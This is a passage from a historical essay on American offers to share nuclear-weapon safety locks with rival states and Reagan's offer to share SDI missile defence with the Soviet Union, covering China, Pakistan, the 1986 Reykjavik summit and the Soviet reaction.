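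### Ideas and know-how

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding asked why this kind of sharing sometimes works and sometimes does not. His article "Keep your enemies safer" (2024) uses archival records and interviews to compare four cases in which American officials considered helping another nuclear state: the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, Russia from the mid-1990s, China in the 1990s and Pakistan around 2000. The United States helped the Soviet Union and Russia but withheld its locks from China and Pakistan.

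Ding's explanation is based on how complicated the technology is. For a simple lock, sharing the idea is enough, because competent engineers can build one once they know that it exists and what it is for. With a more advanced system, much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, which means engineers learn it by practice and cannot fully write it down. They have to pass it on through long contact with the people who will use it. This contact is more likely to reveal warhead secrets, so in Ding's account it depends on trust that scientists on the two sides have already built.

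American help to France shows how much one country can teach another without handing over a design. According to Sanger and Broad, secret talks to improve French warheads began in the early 1970s, and Washington devised a method called "negative guidance" to get around legal limits. French scientists described their approach, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. Much of what experienced engineers know is which designs will fail, and the American answers saved the French from wasting years on them. But France had to describe its own warheads in detail to foreigners, which an ally might accept but few rivals would.

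### Securing Russian warheads

The Soviet collapse led to a far larger programme, later called Cooperative Threat Reduction. In November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved, Congress passed a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million in the first year on helping secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The Pentagon supplied armoured blankets to protect warheads in transit, safer railcars and emergency equipment, and later helped secure storage sites. The Pentagon and the Department of Energy, which ran a parallel programme, together improved security at 97 Russian warhead sites. Cooperative Threat Reduction also helped deactivate more than 7,500 strategic warheads across the former Soviet Union.

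Russia already had its own locks, so most of this help went into guarding warheads rather than redesigning them. But weapons scientists from the two countries also worked together directly, through a programme between American and Russian laboratories that Siegfried Hecker, who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, helped start. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement on exchanging technical information about warhead safety and security. Sanger and Broad report that both countries declassified warhead information to speed up this exchange. This fits Ding's account well, since the contact came first and the more sensitive exchanges followed.

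There is no known confirmed theft of a Russian warhead. This is consistent with the programme having worked, but Russian guards might have prevented any thefts without it. The deactivated warheads are a firmer result because people could count them. The programme depended on Russia's consent throughout. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining joint work on nuclear security at the end of 2014, after it annexed Crimea and relations collapsed.

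### What China asked for

China wanted help with permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, at least a decade before the Clinton administration considered whether to provide it. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. According to Hecker, Agnew's hosts asked for help with PALs and he took the request to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which Agnew thought was very short-sighted.

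The locks' existence had been public for about twenty years by then, but Chinese specialists still asked for help. This suggests that they wanted know-how as well as the idea, as Ding's theory would predict.

In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues told the Energy Department that China had built its arsenal mainly for reliability and relied on strict procedures to keep it safe. Chinese warheads did not appear to be one-point safe and apparently lacked insensitive explosives. Hecker's group also thought that Russia might already have helped China with PALs, in which case the American refusal had merely led China to another supplier.

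The Clinton administration decided against sharing the locks. According to Sanger and Broad, experts inside the administration feared that the technology would improve Chinese warheads and give China insight into how American systems worked.

Hecker's history also complicates Ding's explanation. By 1994 American and Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting each other for years. Yu Min, known as the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb, had visited Los Alamos in 1988, and a group from Los Alamos had toured Lop Nur in 1990. When Hecker visited China's main weapons institute in October 1994, he learned more about the programme than any American before him. His hosts were interested in working on weapon safety. He recommended starting with basic science to build trust, and Charles Curtis, the under secretary of energy who backed the Russian programme, supported him.

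The State Department then narrowed the plan, limiting the initial work to non-proliferation and safeguarding nuclear material, and officials from six agencies oversaw the laboratories' contacts with China. Hecker says most of Washington was concerned about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Under these rules, he writes, the laboratories lost the close ties they had built with Chinese weapons scientists. The two sides still ran workshops and joint projects, and in June 1998 they spent a week in Beijing demonstrating ways to protect and account for nuclear material. The programme collapsed in 1999, after a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen American warhead designs.

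So weak ties between scientists cannot fully explain the failure with China. The ties were growing until the American government stopped their growth. In the same year, it let the same laboratories cooperate much more closely with Russia, where the Soviet collapse had made the danger of stolen weapons seem urgent. Ding could reply that the Chinese ties were never as deep as the Russian ones, but Washington's restrictions were part of the reason. Hecker took part in these events and has a stake in how they are told, since the espionage charges concerned the laboratory he had run. Still, the sequence of decisions he describes suggests that political judgement mattered at least as much as the difficulty of the technology.

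### Pakistan and the hidden off-switch

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that the Taliban or other militants might try to obtain Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The Bush administration debated whether to offer Pakistan permissive action links (PALs), which lock a weapon against unauthorised use. Many government nuclear experts were in favour, but lawyers concluded that aiding Pakistan's weapons programme, even with protective equipment, would violate American and international law. Other officials worried that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from the locks.

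The administration gave other help instead. Sanger and Broad put the cost at almost $100 million over six years, slightly less than one per cent of the known American aid to Pakistan in that time. The money went on training, fences, surveillance systems, helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detectors and a training centre that was still far from finished in late 2007. Pakistan often would not show American officials where or how it used the equipment, because it did not want to reveal where its weapons were or how much bomb fuel it was making. One former official said that "you are never sure what you really accomplished".

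Accounts differ on whether the United States also helped with the locks. Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) concluded from the Times report that it had not. *The Times's Three-Year Silence* (2007), in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), read the report as more carefully worded than that. CJR said MSNBC had reported less than two weeks earlier that in 2003 the United States secretly gave Pakistani scientists technology and training to develop PALs. The Center for American Progress notes that Pakistan denied reports of such a transfer.

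Pakistan says it has installed coded locks of its own, according to *How Not to Handle Nuclear Security* in Foreign Policy In Focus. The two press accounts could both be roughly right if American experts explained how such locks should work and Pakistani engineers then built them.

Pakistan had its own reason to refuse a finished American lock. Sanger and Broad report that Pakistanis suspected American-made technology in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States turn the weapons off. Pakistan's military also suspected that the whole aid programme was a way to find the arsenal and, if necessary, disable it. According to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007), the Pakistani Foreign Office called the Times story distorted and exaggerated, and insisted that Pakistan's "red lines" on such cooperation had always been clear.

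It was reasonable to suspect a hidden means of disabling the weapons, because some American locks can already disable a weapon on command. A recipient would find it very hard to prove that a tamper-resistant device contained nothing extra. Ukraine depended on Moscow in a similar but milder way. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had thousands of nuclear warheads on its territory but could not readily use the strategic ones, because Moscow held the codes. It gave the weapons up under an agreement reached in 1994.

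A recipient that builds its own lock avoids this danger, and the state that explained the idea reveals much less about its own warheads. Both sides therefore find this arrangement the easiest to accept, but it gives them the least assurance that the weapons are safe, because the state that explained the idea can't check how good the lock is.

### Other objections to helping

Safer weapons may tempt a government to deploy more of them, or to keep them closer to readiness. The American experience in Europe partly supports this, because PALs made it easier to spread weapons across many bases without losing control of them. But dispersal also made the weapons harder to destroy in a surprise attack. China long kept most of its warheads apart from their missiles, and better locks might make its leaders more willing to mount them. The missiles would then be quicker to fire, but less vulnerable to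 an attack on the warhead stores. Whether the rival is better off depends on how likely an unauthorised launch remains once the locks are in place.

Helping new nuclear states might also reward them for building the bomb. Agnew rejected this objection, telling Sanger and Broad that "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this", whether it was India, Pakistan, China or Iran. A government seems very unlikely to spend billions and endure sanctions just to get better locks, but it might value the recognition that comes with American help. When Pakistan tested its first weapons in 1998, the Clinton administration still hoped to make it give them up, and an offer to improve their safety would have suggested that it could keep them. Pakistan kept its weapons even though the locks were withheld, and by 2025 it had an estimated 170 warheads.

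The legal objection is less clear than American officials suggested. The NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to help any *non-nuclear-weapon* state make nuclear weapons. Pakistan counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty because it first tested a bomb after the 1967 cut-off. The clause does not cover help to China, which first tested a bomb in 1964 and so counts as a nuclear-weapon state. Even in Pakistan's case, George Bunn, who helped draft the treaty as a government lawyer, told CJR that it was unclear whether such assistance was legal. American laws on classified warhead data were probably a stronger obstacle in both cases.

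The fear of revealing secrets is better founded, because safety and performance are hard to separate in a warhead. The Chinese scientists whom Hecker met in 1994 said they needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety. Hecker cites research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, who found that a test during that visit demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads and later helped China to put several on one missile. China claimed that a test in July 1996 showed it could use insensitive explosives. American advice on safety could easily have helped to improve performance too. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the PAL precedent to suggest that cooperation on AI safety should favour risk protocols and incident reporting over technical help.

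This risk varied by device. China would have learned almost nothing about an American warhead from a description of a three-number combination lock, but a good deal from an explanation of how to make a warhead one-point safe. By treating the whole subject as too sensitive, Washington also ruled out the cheaper and less revealing kinds of help.

### Effects on the arms race

None of this sharing visibly slowed the competition in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union learned about American locks in 1962 and agreed to improve its safeguards in 1971, but its strategic arsenal grew about sixfold between 1972 and 1990, according to figures Spring cites. Locks give neither side a reason to build fewer warheads, because they don't change how many a country needs to retaliate.

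Russian forces shrank during Cooperative Threat Reduction, but Moscow and Washington had already agreed to deep cuts, and Russia could not afford to keep the Soviet arsenal. American money was valuable because it made the cuts faster and safer, but it did not cause the change in relations that made them possible.

China's case is harder to judge because the United States refused the help China most wanted. Hecker believes that the limited cooperation helped to make China a more responsible nuclear state. He credits it with improving Chinese controls on nuclear material, and describes safety and security practices at one Beijing institute as lax or non-existent in 1994 but dramatically better since. He also says that China is moving towards near parity with Russia and the United States as a nuclear power, so a country can evidently guard its nuclear material better while enlarging its arsenal.

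Political rivalry's effect on technical cooperation is easier to see than the reverse, since rivalry has repeatedly ended such cooperation. In 2016 China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement between the two countries on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

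## Reagan's offer to share missile defence with the Soviet Union

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles obsolete. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), examined interceptors, lasers and particle beams, some of them on satellites, to attack Soviet missiles at every stage of flight. Soviet leaders immediately accused Reagan of trying to take away their ability to retaliate after an American first strike.

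*Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Pavel Podvig's study of Soviet official papers, explains that this was how both capitals usually thought about defences. American intelligence agencies wrote in 1983 that Moscow probably had little confidence in its own missile defences against a full American attack, but would value them against a weakened retaliatory attack. SDI also came when the United States was modernising its strategic missiles and preparing to put new ones in Europe, within a few minutes' flight of Soviet targets.

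Reagan answered these suspicions by promising the Soviet Union the same defence. Within a week of the speech he told reporters that a future president could offer it to Moscow to prove that nobody needed the missiles any more. In a televised election debate in October 1984, he said that he would demonstrate the system to the Soviets and even give it to them if both sides then got rid of their nuclear weapons. His opponent, Walter Mondale, was appalled by the idea of handing over the country's most advanced technology. Reagan repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, at their first summit in Geneva in November 1985. According to the Nuclear Museum, Gorbachev did not find it credible.

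The Americans also had a more modest proposal, known as "open laboratories", under which scientists from each country would share information by visiting the places where the other worked on missile defence. Reagan wanted these visits to make missile defence research acceptable. Visitors might learn whether a laser was powerful enough to hit targets on the ground, but not what the other government would do with it in ten years' time. Gorbachev wanted visits to confirm that the research had stopped. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that he said after the summit that the Soviet Union would open its space research laboratories, to prove it was not doing similar work, if Reagan dropped SDI.

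### Keyworth's plan for joint control

George "Jay" Keyworth, a physicist and Reagan's science adviser, thought that the two countries should control the system together. He worked out the idea in the autumn of 1985 with Herbert Meyer, an aide to the CIA director, William Casey. A source note in *SDI and Strategic Modernization*, part of the State Department's published records, quotes the message Meyer sent with their paper on 3 October. Meyer wrote that they had considered adding a paragraph on the technology of joint control but left it out because it would distract the reader: "Our basic point is that this is a political proposal."

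On 17 December Keyworth wrote to Reagan suggesting joint US-Soviet control over missile defences in space. Joint control was politically attractive because it would have avoided the commitment problem. If Moscow had shared control from the start, it would not have had to rely on the goodwill of a future president.

Officials from several agencies studied the plan for about half a year. In July 1986 John Poindexter, the national security adviser, reported the results to Reagan. According to Poindexter, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*, Keyworth's idea had been very useful as a starting point, because it led the officials to write general criteria for any scheme to share the benefits of missile defence:

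- **Strategic criteria.** The scheme had to fit the American strategic concept, keep crises stable and allow verification. It could not weaken the allies or the alliances, harm American intelligence gathering, or undermine the American ability to build an effective defence. It also had to show credibly that the United States was not seeking superiority.
- **Technological criteria.** The scheme had to comply with American policy on technology transfer and, where appropriate, give each side access to the other's advances. It had to be technically possible, and nobody should be able to circumvent or counter it.
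- **Cost criterion.** Sharing could not add more to the cost of the defence than the United States would gain from it.

The officials concluded that Keyworth's plan had serious flaws. Depending on how the two countries carried it out, the Soviets might be able to secretly circumvent the defence or learn enough about it to develop countermeasures.

Trying to design such a system makes these objections clearer. If each government had a key and the interceptors fired only when both keys were turned, the system would be useful against an accidental launch or a third country, but not against a deliberate attack by either partner, because the attacker would withhold its key. If one key were enough, the United States could strike first and then use the shield to stop Soviet retaliation, which is what Moscow feared.

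A third design would fire automatically at any long-range missile, whichever country launched it, and neither government could turn it off. Only this version would protect each country from the other without helping either to attack. But each would need to be certain that the other had not hidden a switch in the satellites or software. Soviet engineers could not establish this without examining the sensors, computers and communication links very closely, which would also teach them a great deal about how to blind or deceive them. Without that access, the Soviets would have little assurance that the system would stop an American missile. Pakistan's generals later had a similar worry about American locks for nuclear weapons, but a hidden switch in a shared shield would have mattered far more, because it could have decided a nuclear war.

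The officials' objections were therefore serious. The Soviets could have made the first one even more strongly, because American engineers would have built most of the system. Both objections would have mattered less if the two countries had first given up most of their missiles.

Some of the criteria would have ruled out almost any proposal. No one could promise that a defence, shared or not, would be invulnerable to countermeasures. American policy on technology transfer existed largely to keep advanced equipment away from the Soviet Union, so sharing more valuable technology would have been better evidence of American good faith but a plainer breach of the rules.

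Poindexter did not tell Reagan to drop the subject. His officials had identified options ranging from sharing research results to sharing the defence technology itself, and they planned to evaluate several, including other forms of shared control. Poindexter said the overriding aim was to find the best way to show Moscow that the United States sought no unilateral advantage.

### The June 1986 guidance

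Reagan had meanwhile worked out his own plan. In the spring of 1986 the Soviets offered to cut strategic offensive forces by half if the two countries defined what research the ABM Treaty allowed and stayed within that definition for 15 to 20 years. Reagan's advisers met on 6 June to discuss how to respond.

According to the Office of the Historian's *Talking Points Prepared in the National Security Council*, Poindexter opened by warning that SDI was years away from any decision on deployment. The administration had about two years left to establish it firmly enough to survive under later presidents, and Congress was looking for things to cut. His list of tasks began with securing lasting support in Congress and ended with finding a way to share the benefits with the Soviets, "as the President has said he wants to do".

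Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, wrote in his notes that Reagan refused to make SDI a bargaining chip, but asked for anything the United States could offer to show that it did not want a first-strike capability (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum for the Record*, 1986). Reagan suggested inviting the Soviets to watch the tests once a system was ready. Deployment would then depend on the complete, verified elimination of nuclear weapons, and the United States would make the defence available to the Soviets and the world.

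The group met again on 12 June. Weinberger warned that Congress would not pay for SDI if the administration agreed not to deploy it, according to the minutes (National Security Archive, *National Security Planning Group Meeting*, 1986). He was willing to propose eliminating ballistic missiles, as long as SDI was deployed in step with the reductions. Casey thought sharing needed more work, perhaps along the lines of open laboratories. George Shultz, the secretary of state, liked Weinberger's proposal and said that SDI could serve as insurance against Soviet cheating. General John Wickham, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw no need for new proposals.

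Reagan said that the United States did not want a first-strike capability, but that the Soviets probably would not believe it. He thought the recent Chernobyl disaster had changed Gorbachev's view of nuclear war and that the time was right for something dramatic. Poindexter then summarised the president's position in writing. The guidance had four steps:

1. The United States would continue SDI research at its current pace and acknowledge that the Soviets were free to continue theirs.
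2. When either side's research reached the point of testing, it would invite the other side to observe.
3. Neither side would deploy a system until both had agreed on reductions in ballistic missiles. Deployments would then proceed in phases linked to the actual reductions.
4. Once tests that both had witnessed showed that a system worked, its owner would share it with the other side. The eventual goal was to share it with "all responsible nations of the world".

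This plan was more careful than Reagan's public remarks had suggested. It would have required the owner of the technology to start sharing it after successful tests, possibly before the owner had a working shield over its own country. At that point Washington would still have had some reason to keep its word.

The third step was risky, however, because cutting missiles while adding city defences brings the most dangerous part of the transition closer. Suppose the two countries in the earlier example have each cut their 500 missiles to 250, each carrying two warheads. A first strike would leave the victim with 50 missiles and 100 warheads. An attacker could then escape unharmed with 100 interceptors around its cities, whereas before the cuts it would have needed 200. If the victim also had 100 interceptors, 150 warheads would still land on it.

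At the 12 June meeting, James Baker, the treasury secretary, asked whether the United States would agree to share before giving up its missiles. Weinberger also saw a problem with the timing, which Reagan left to the negotiators. Reagan's condition for deployment kept changing. On 6 June it was the elimination of nuclear weapons. At the meeting he said it was the elimination of ballistic missiles, but the written guidance required only an agreement to reduce them.

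The next day Shultz met Reagan to make sure they understood each other. According to the U.S. State Department, he said the key aim was to work out "how to lock in SDI" for later administrations. He thought the United States could safely promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for five or six years, because it would not be ready to decide on deployment before then. The Soviets had said that deep reductions would take about as long. Linking the promise to the reductions would make SDI a means of enforcing them. Reagan said this seemed close to his own idea, in which both sides would share their knowledge, watch each other's tests and deploy defences as they eliminated their intercontinental missiles. A treaty on those terms would lock SDI in.

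### What reached Gorbachev in July

Reagan wrote to Gorbachev on 25 July 1986. The White House would not discuss the letter's contents, but the main terms soon leaked. Until the end of 1991, both countries would do only the research, development and testing that the ABM Treaty permitted. After that, a country that wanted to deploy a defence would have to propose a plan for sharing its benefits and for eliminating ballistic missiles. If two years of negotiation produced no agreement, either side could deploy after giving six months' notice. Together, these periods came to about seven and a half years.

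Like the June guidance, the letter allowed research and linked sharing to disarmament. But under the guidance neither side could deploy without an agreement on reductions, while the letter let either side deploy after two years of failed talks. The letter also replaced the duty to share a working system with a duty to propose a plan for sharing the benefits.

The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 250* contains Reagan's account of how the offer changed. He began with the idea of turning his promise to share into a concrete proposal. Weinberger then pointed out that it made little sense to share a defence with a country that kept large numbers of missiles to defeat it. Reagan's advisers agreed, so the letter called for eliminating ballistic missiles.

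Weinberger had a good point, but his condition changed the offer. Reagan had wanted to share the system so that the Soviets would stop fearing it. Under Weinberger's condition, they would have to give up the missiles that could overwhelm an American shield before they received anything.

The meaning of "benefits" was also unclear. At a meeting in February 1987, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, Shultz reminded his colleagues that the United States was offering to share the benefits of SDI, not the technology. He said that eliminating all ballistic missiles was a clear way for the whole world to share those benefits. On that interpretation, the United States could have kept its promise without giving the Soviet Union any components.

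Even this version alarmed some of SDI's supporters. Time reported that many people saw the seven-and-a-half-year timetable as a victory for Shultz and the advocates of arms control. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, complained to Peter Rodman of the National Security Council staff that such a long pledge would reduce SDI to a bargaining chip and demoralise its backers in Congress. In *Electronic Message From Peter Rodman of the National Security Council Staff*, Rodman advised Poindexter to tell Congress that Reagan had not agreed to delay SDI in any sense. He wrote that the timetable matched the schedule the administration already expected to follow, and might even be faster. If Rodman was right, the United States gave up almost nothing by agreeing to wait, and Moscow had little reason to make concessions in return.

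### Two days at Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. According to the U.S. State Department, Gorbachev opened by proposing to halve strategic offensive arms and remove American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe. He also proposed that for ten years both countries stay in the ABM Treaty and keep work on space-based missile defence inside laboratories.

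The Soviet position on SDI had already softened. In an earlier letter, held by the National Security Archive, Gorbachev had asked Reagan to observe the ABM Treaty strictly for up to 15 years. In June a Soviet deputy foreign minister had said prototypes and mock-ups should be off limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Official Asserts Soviets Wouldn't Oppose 'Star Wars' Lab Research*. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev was willing to allow both if they stayed in the laboratory.

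Reagan made his case for SDI that afternoon and again offered to share it. Gorbachev said he could not take the idea seriously because the United States would not let the Soviet Union have oil-drilling equipment, automated machine tools or even milking machinery. He said that sharing SDI would be a second American revolution, and that revolutions did not happen very often. Reagan replied that he would give up the programme if he thought its benefits would not be shared.

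Gorbachev judged an unenforceable promise by how the United States was already behaving, which was a sensible test. Western export controls kept a wide range of industrial goods from the Soviet bloc, and the Soviet Union had nothing comparable to SDI to threaten to withhold in return. Reagan had no smaller example of sharing to point to, though an American might have answered that the controls belonged to a rivalry Reagan hoped to end, and that he would share the system only after the missiles were gone.

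On Sunday morning Reagan tried to make the promise firmer. According to the U.S. State Department's record of that session, he said the United States had proposed a binding treaty to share any research with a potential use in defence. He explained that it would do so out of self-interest, because a technology that everyone had would threaten no one. As the earlier example showed, this is true only if both sides' retaliatory forces are safe or the missiles are already gone. Gorbachev did not accept the offer. He said once countries started to reduce nuclear arms, each had to be certain that the other could not act behind its back.

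Shultz then suggested that negotiators discuss how the two sides might move together towards relying more on defences. Gorbachev interrupted to say that the Soviets did not recognise the concept. He said that the United States intended to deploy SDI and that the Soviets would not help it do so. He was rejecting the transition that sharing was supposed to make safe. Later he joked that some people thought he was secretly encouraging SDI to increase the American defence burden.

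The final session began that afternoon. Both sides revised their proposals, and by the end they agreed on a surprising amount:

| | Final American text | Soviet text |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty | None for ten years | None for ten years |
| Work on missile defence in those years | Research, development and testing that the treaty permits | No testing of space components outside laboratories |
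| First five years | Halve strategic offensive arms | Halve strategic offensive arms |
| Next five years | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles | Eliminate all remaining strategic offensive arms |
| After ten years | Either side may deploy defences unless both agree otherwise | The two sides negotiate a solution acceptable to both |

Neither text mentioned sharing missile defence. In the U.S. State Department's record of the session, Reagan says briefly that the United States would make its defence available to the Soviets if they wanted it. The last American offer did not include the binding treaty he had talked about that morning.

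The two texts also differed over which weapons to eliminate. The American one covered ballistic missiles and would have left both countries with bombers and cruise missiles, while the Soviet one covered strategic bombers as well. Reagan said it would be fine with him if they eliminated all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it."

Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on whether to confine testing of space-based defences to laboratories. The ABM Treaty prohibited the development and testing of space-based systems, but since October 1985 the Reagan administration had argued that this ban did not apply to newer technologies such as lasers. A promise to do only what the treaty permitted would therefore have meant different things to the two governments. Gorbachev noticed that the word "laboratory" was missing from the final American text and asked whether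 the Americans had left it out on purpose, and Reagan confirmed that they had.

Gorbachev said he could not give up the word "laboratory", because without it the United States might spend ten years testing weapons in space and end up with a large-scale defence ready to deploy. Reagan answered that research starts in a laboratory, but that eventually "you must go outdoors" to test the results. He had promised Americans not to give up SDI, and conservatives at home were already attacking him, so he asked Gorbachev to concede the point as a favour. Gorbachev replied that he could have understood a request to buy American grain, but that this was a matter of principle, and people in Moscow would call him a fool if he accepted. He said he would sign within two minutes if Reagan agreed to ban the tests in space. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended.

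Reagan kept asking why anyone would object to a defence against missiles that no longer existed. That was a fair question about the period after ten years, but Gorbachev was mainly worried about the years before then. If the agreement collapsed after six years, the Soviet Union would have given up more than half of its strategic weapons, leaving forces that were easier to stop, and it might face an American defence already tested in space for years. Keeping the work in laboratories would have given Moscow more time to rebuild before the United States could deploy anything.

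It is much less clear that the limit would have ruined SDI. Podvig reports that a Soviet government commission led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes of laser and beam weapons before about 2000. Rodman's comments on the July timetable also suggest that the Americans were in no hurry to deploy. The political danger was probably greater than the technical one, since Congress might have lost interest in a defence confined to the laboratory for a decade.

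### From Reykjavik to Moscow

Reagan described the offer on television after he returned. In the text held by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, he says he proposed signing a treaty immediately that would let the Soviets observe future tests. If the system proved practical, both sides would eliminate their offensive missiles and then share the benefits of the defence.

On 3 November Reagan ordered his government to plan for a world without ballistic missiles. James Graham Wilson, who compiled the State Department's volume on these years, describes the response in *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter* (Wilson, 2025). The military chiefs disliked the idea. Wickham, the army's chief of staff, said that modernising his ground forces early enough to fit the timetable would cost an estimated $180 billion. The Joint Chiefs eventually concluded that the United States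 could make the change by 1996 and avoid either added risk or added cost, but not both. In April 1987 Frank Carlucci, Poindexter's successor, recommended no further work on the plan unless the Soviets moved towards it.

The United States would share SDI only after the missiles had gone, and the American government was not ready to eliminate them. Even if Gorbachev had decided that spring that Reagan was sincere, the sharing offer would have had no practical plan behind it.

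Reagan was still interested in sharing, and at the February 1987 meeting he proposed an international SDI that would hit any ballistic missile, whoever fired it, while an international group monitored the work. This resembled the automatic version of joint control, and Carlucci told him that officials were already studying the general idea in secret. But Reagan's version gave the rest of the world very little control. He said "Hell no!" when Weinberger asked whether the United States would wait for Soviet agreement.

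His advisers raised practical objections. Paul Nitze, the arms-control adviser, thought the Soviets would try to fill the monitoring group with countries they could influence. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the plan would require a whole new kind of negotiation. Weinberger said the idea of sharing had always "scared the pants off some".

As a possible way around the laboratory dispute, the State Department favoured negotiating technical limits on tests in space. The two sides could freely test lasers below an agreed power and mirror size, and interceptors below an agreed speed, as research, but would restrict anything more capable. Weinberger did not want to negotiate power limits with the Soviets, and Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms-control agency, thought that nobody could verify the limits. Shultz refused to discuss the proposal at the meeting because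 he expected the group to leak it.

The Soviets also became more flexible. By September 1987 they were focusing less on SDI's testing and more on its deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Shift on 'Star Wars' Tests Indicated*. That December they signed the treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles without first getting limits on SDI.

The leaders returned to the subject at the Moscow summit in May 1988. Reagan said the United States would make a workable system available to all countries and would not deploy it until nuclear weapons had been eliminated. Gorbachev asked why anyone would then need it. Reagan replied that it would guard against a madman building a bomb again, and compared it to the gas masks people kept after the First World War.

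When Reagan reminded him of the offer to share, Gorbachev gave a new reason for doubting it. According to the U.S. State Department's record, he pointed out that the Americans had refused to let Soviet inspectors look for cruise missiles aboard American warships, so he doubted that they would open their laboratories. Carlucci, by then defence secretary, replied that verifying an operational weapon was different from exchanging research data and observing tests. This was true, but Gorbachev said he was not convinced. He also said that SDI weapons might attack targets on Earth, and asked why one country should make it easy for another to build them.

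In 1989, after Reagan left office, the United States invited up to ten Soviet specialists to visit two laboratories that worked on SDI, a company laboratory in California and a government one in New Mexico. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Invites Soviets to Visit 'Star Wars' Facilities in Orange County* quotes the chief American negotiator as saying that the invitation came without conditions, although he hoped it would lead to an exchange of visits. The offer was much smaller than Reagan's, but American officials said that the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, responded positively. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, then president of Russia, revived the larger idea of a shared defence.

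### How the Soviet Union responded

Reagan's offer did not persuade the Soviet Union to wait for American technology. On 15 July 1985, more than two years after he first suggested sharing, Soviet leaders approved a large programme of their own. They wanted the technology for a layered defence, on the ground and in space, to be available by 1995 in case they needed it, but as Podvig shows, they did not commit to deploying anything.

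One half of the programme, called D-20, covered ground-based defences. It included new versions of the system around Moscow, a mobile system to protect especially important sites, and a short-range defence for missile silos called Sambo, which apparently used metal rods to destroy incoming warheads. The other half, SK-1000, covered space-based defences, anti-satellite weapons and weapons for attacking the Earth from space. The Soviet government was exploring this last kind of weapon even though it accused the United States of planning to attack the ground from space.

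SDI was only partly responsible for these projects. Many had started in the 1970s, and Soviet defence companies used the American programme to win support for things they already wanted to build. Skif, a space-based laser, dated from 1976. Podvig found no direct evidence that SDI caused the project to speed up in 1984, though SDI probably made the project easier to promote. Kontakt, an anti-satellite rocket designed to be launched from a fighter aircraft, was a direct response to a similar American weapon that was not part of SDI. The Soviet government approved Kontakt two weeks after the second test of the American weapon.

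The Soviet defence industry usually made decisions without considering whether a new system might be destabilising. So even if Gorbachev had trusted Reagan, he would have had to overrule powerful organisations that benefited from the competition.

The Soviet Union soon concentrated on countering SDI rather than matching it, with advanced missiles that could get through a defence and anti-satellite weapons that could attack the parts in space. Podvig (2013) argues that this was the opposite of what some American supporters of SDI had hoped. They expected it to convince Moscow that spending money on missiles was futile, but the Soviet Union began several projects in the mid-1980s to build better intercontinental missiles. Some of the countermeasure programmes survive today. This fits McNamara's action-reaction argument, though the Soviets relied on quality as well as numbers.

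### Whether a more credible offer would have helped

Reagan seems to have meant his offer to share missile defence. He argued for sharing in private meetings, where he had no Soviet or American audience to impress, and returned to the idea when his advisers would have preferred him to drop it. Wilson at first doubted that Reagan really wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but became convinced after studying the records for two decades. Reagan's wish to share followed from that aim, because it would be easier for everyone to disarm if everyone had a defence.

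The offer was also a way to protect SDI at home. Poindexter's talking points in June 1986 listed sharing alongside securing lasting support in Congress, and Shultz spoke openly of locking the programme in. Reagan said in February 1987 that he would love to see Congress try to cut the funds for an SDI with international backing. He had earlier said he wanted the Soviets to agree to sharing in advance so that everyone would know they had accepted the American programme. These motives are consistent with sincerity, since he could hardly share a system that Congress had cancelled. But they gave Gorbachev another reason for caution, because accepting Reagan's promise would have helped him build the shield even if a later president did not keep that promise.

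At Reykjavik, the argument over tests did more to prevent an agreement than the argument over sharing. Gorbachev told Reagan he would sign if tests stayed in laboratories, and he did not ask for a better promise to share. He was even willing to let the United States continue SDI after ten years if negotiations led to that. Podvig's evidence supports this view by showing that the Soviets had long believed they could not reduce offensive forces without limiting defences, whatever they thought of SDI in particular.

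The disputes over sharing and testing were connected. A Soviet leader who was sure of receiving the same system at the same time would have had less to fear from American tests. Gorbachev wanted tests limited to the laboratory because he could observe whether the United States was complying. He could learn whether Reagan's successors would share the system only when it was too late to do much about it. Even a completely credible promise to share would not have answered all his objections, because both countries could have used weapons in orbit against targets on the ground.

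Washington might have made the promise more believable by first acting on a small part of it. It could have opened a laboratory in 1986 without conditions, as it offered to do three years later, or relaxed its export controls on civilian machinery. Neither step would have settled the dispute over tests, but relaxing the controls would have answered Gorbachev's complaint that the United States would not share even milking machines.

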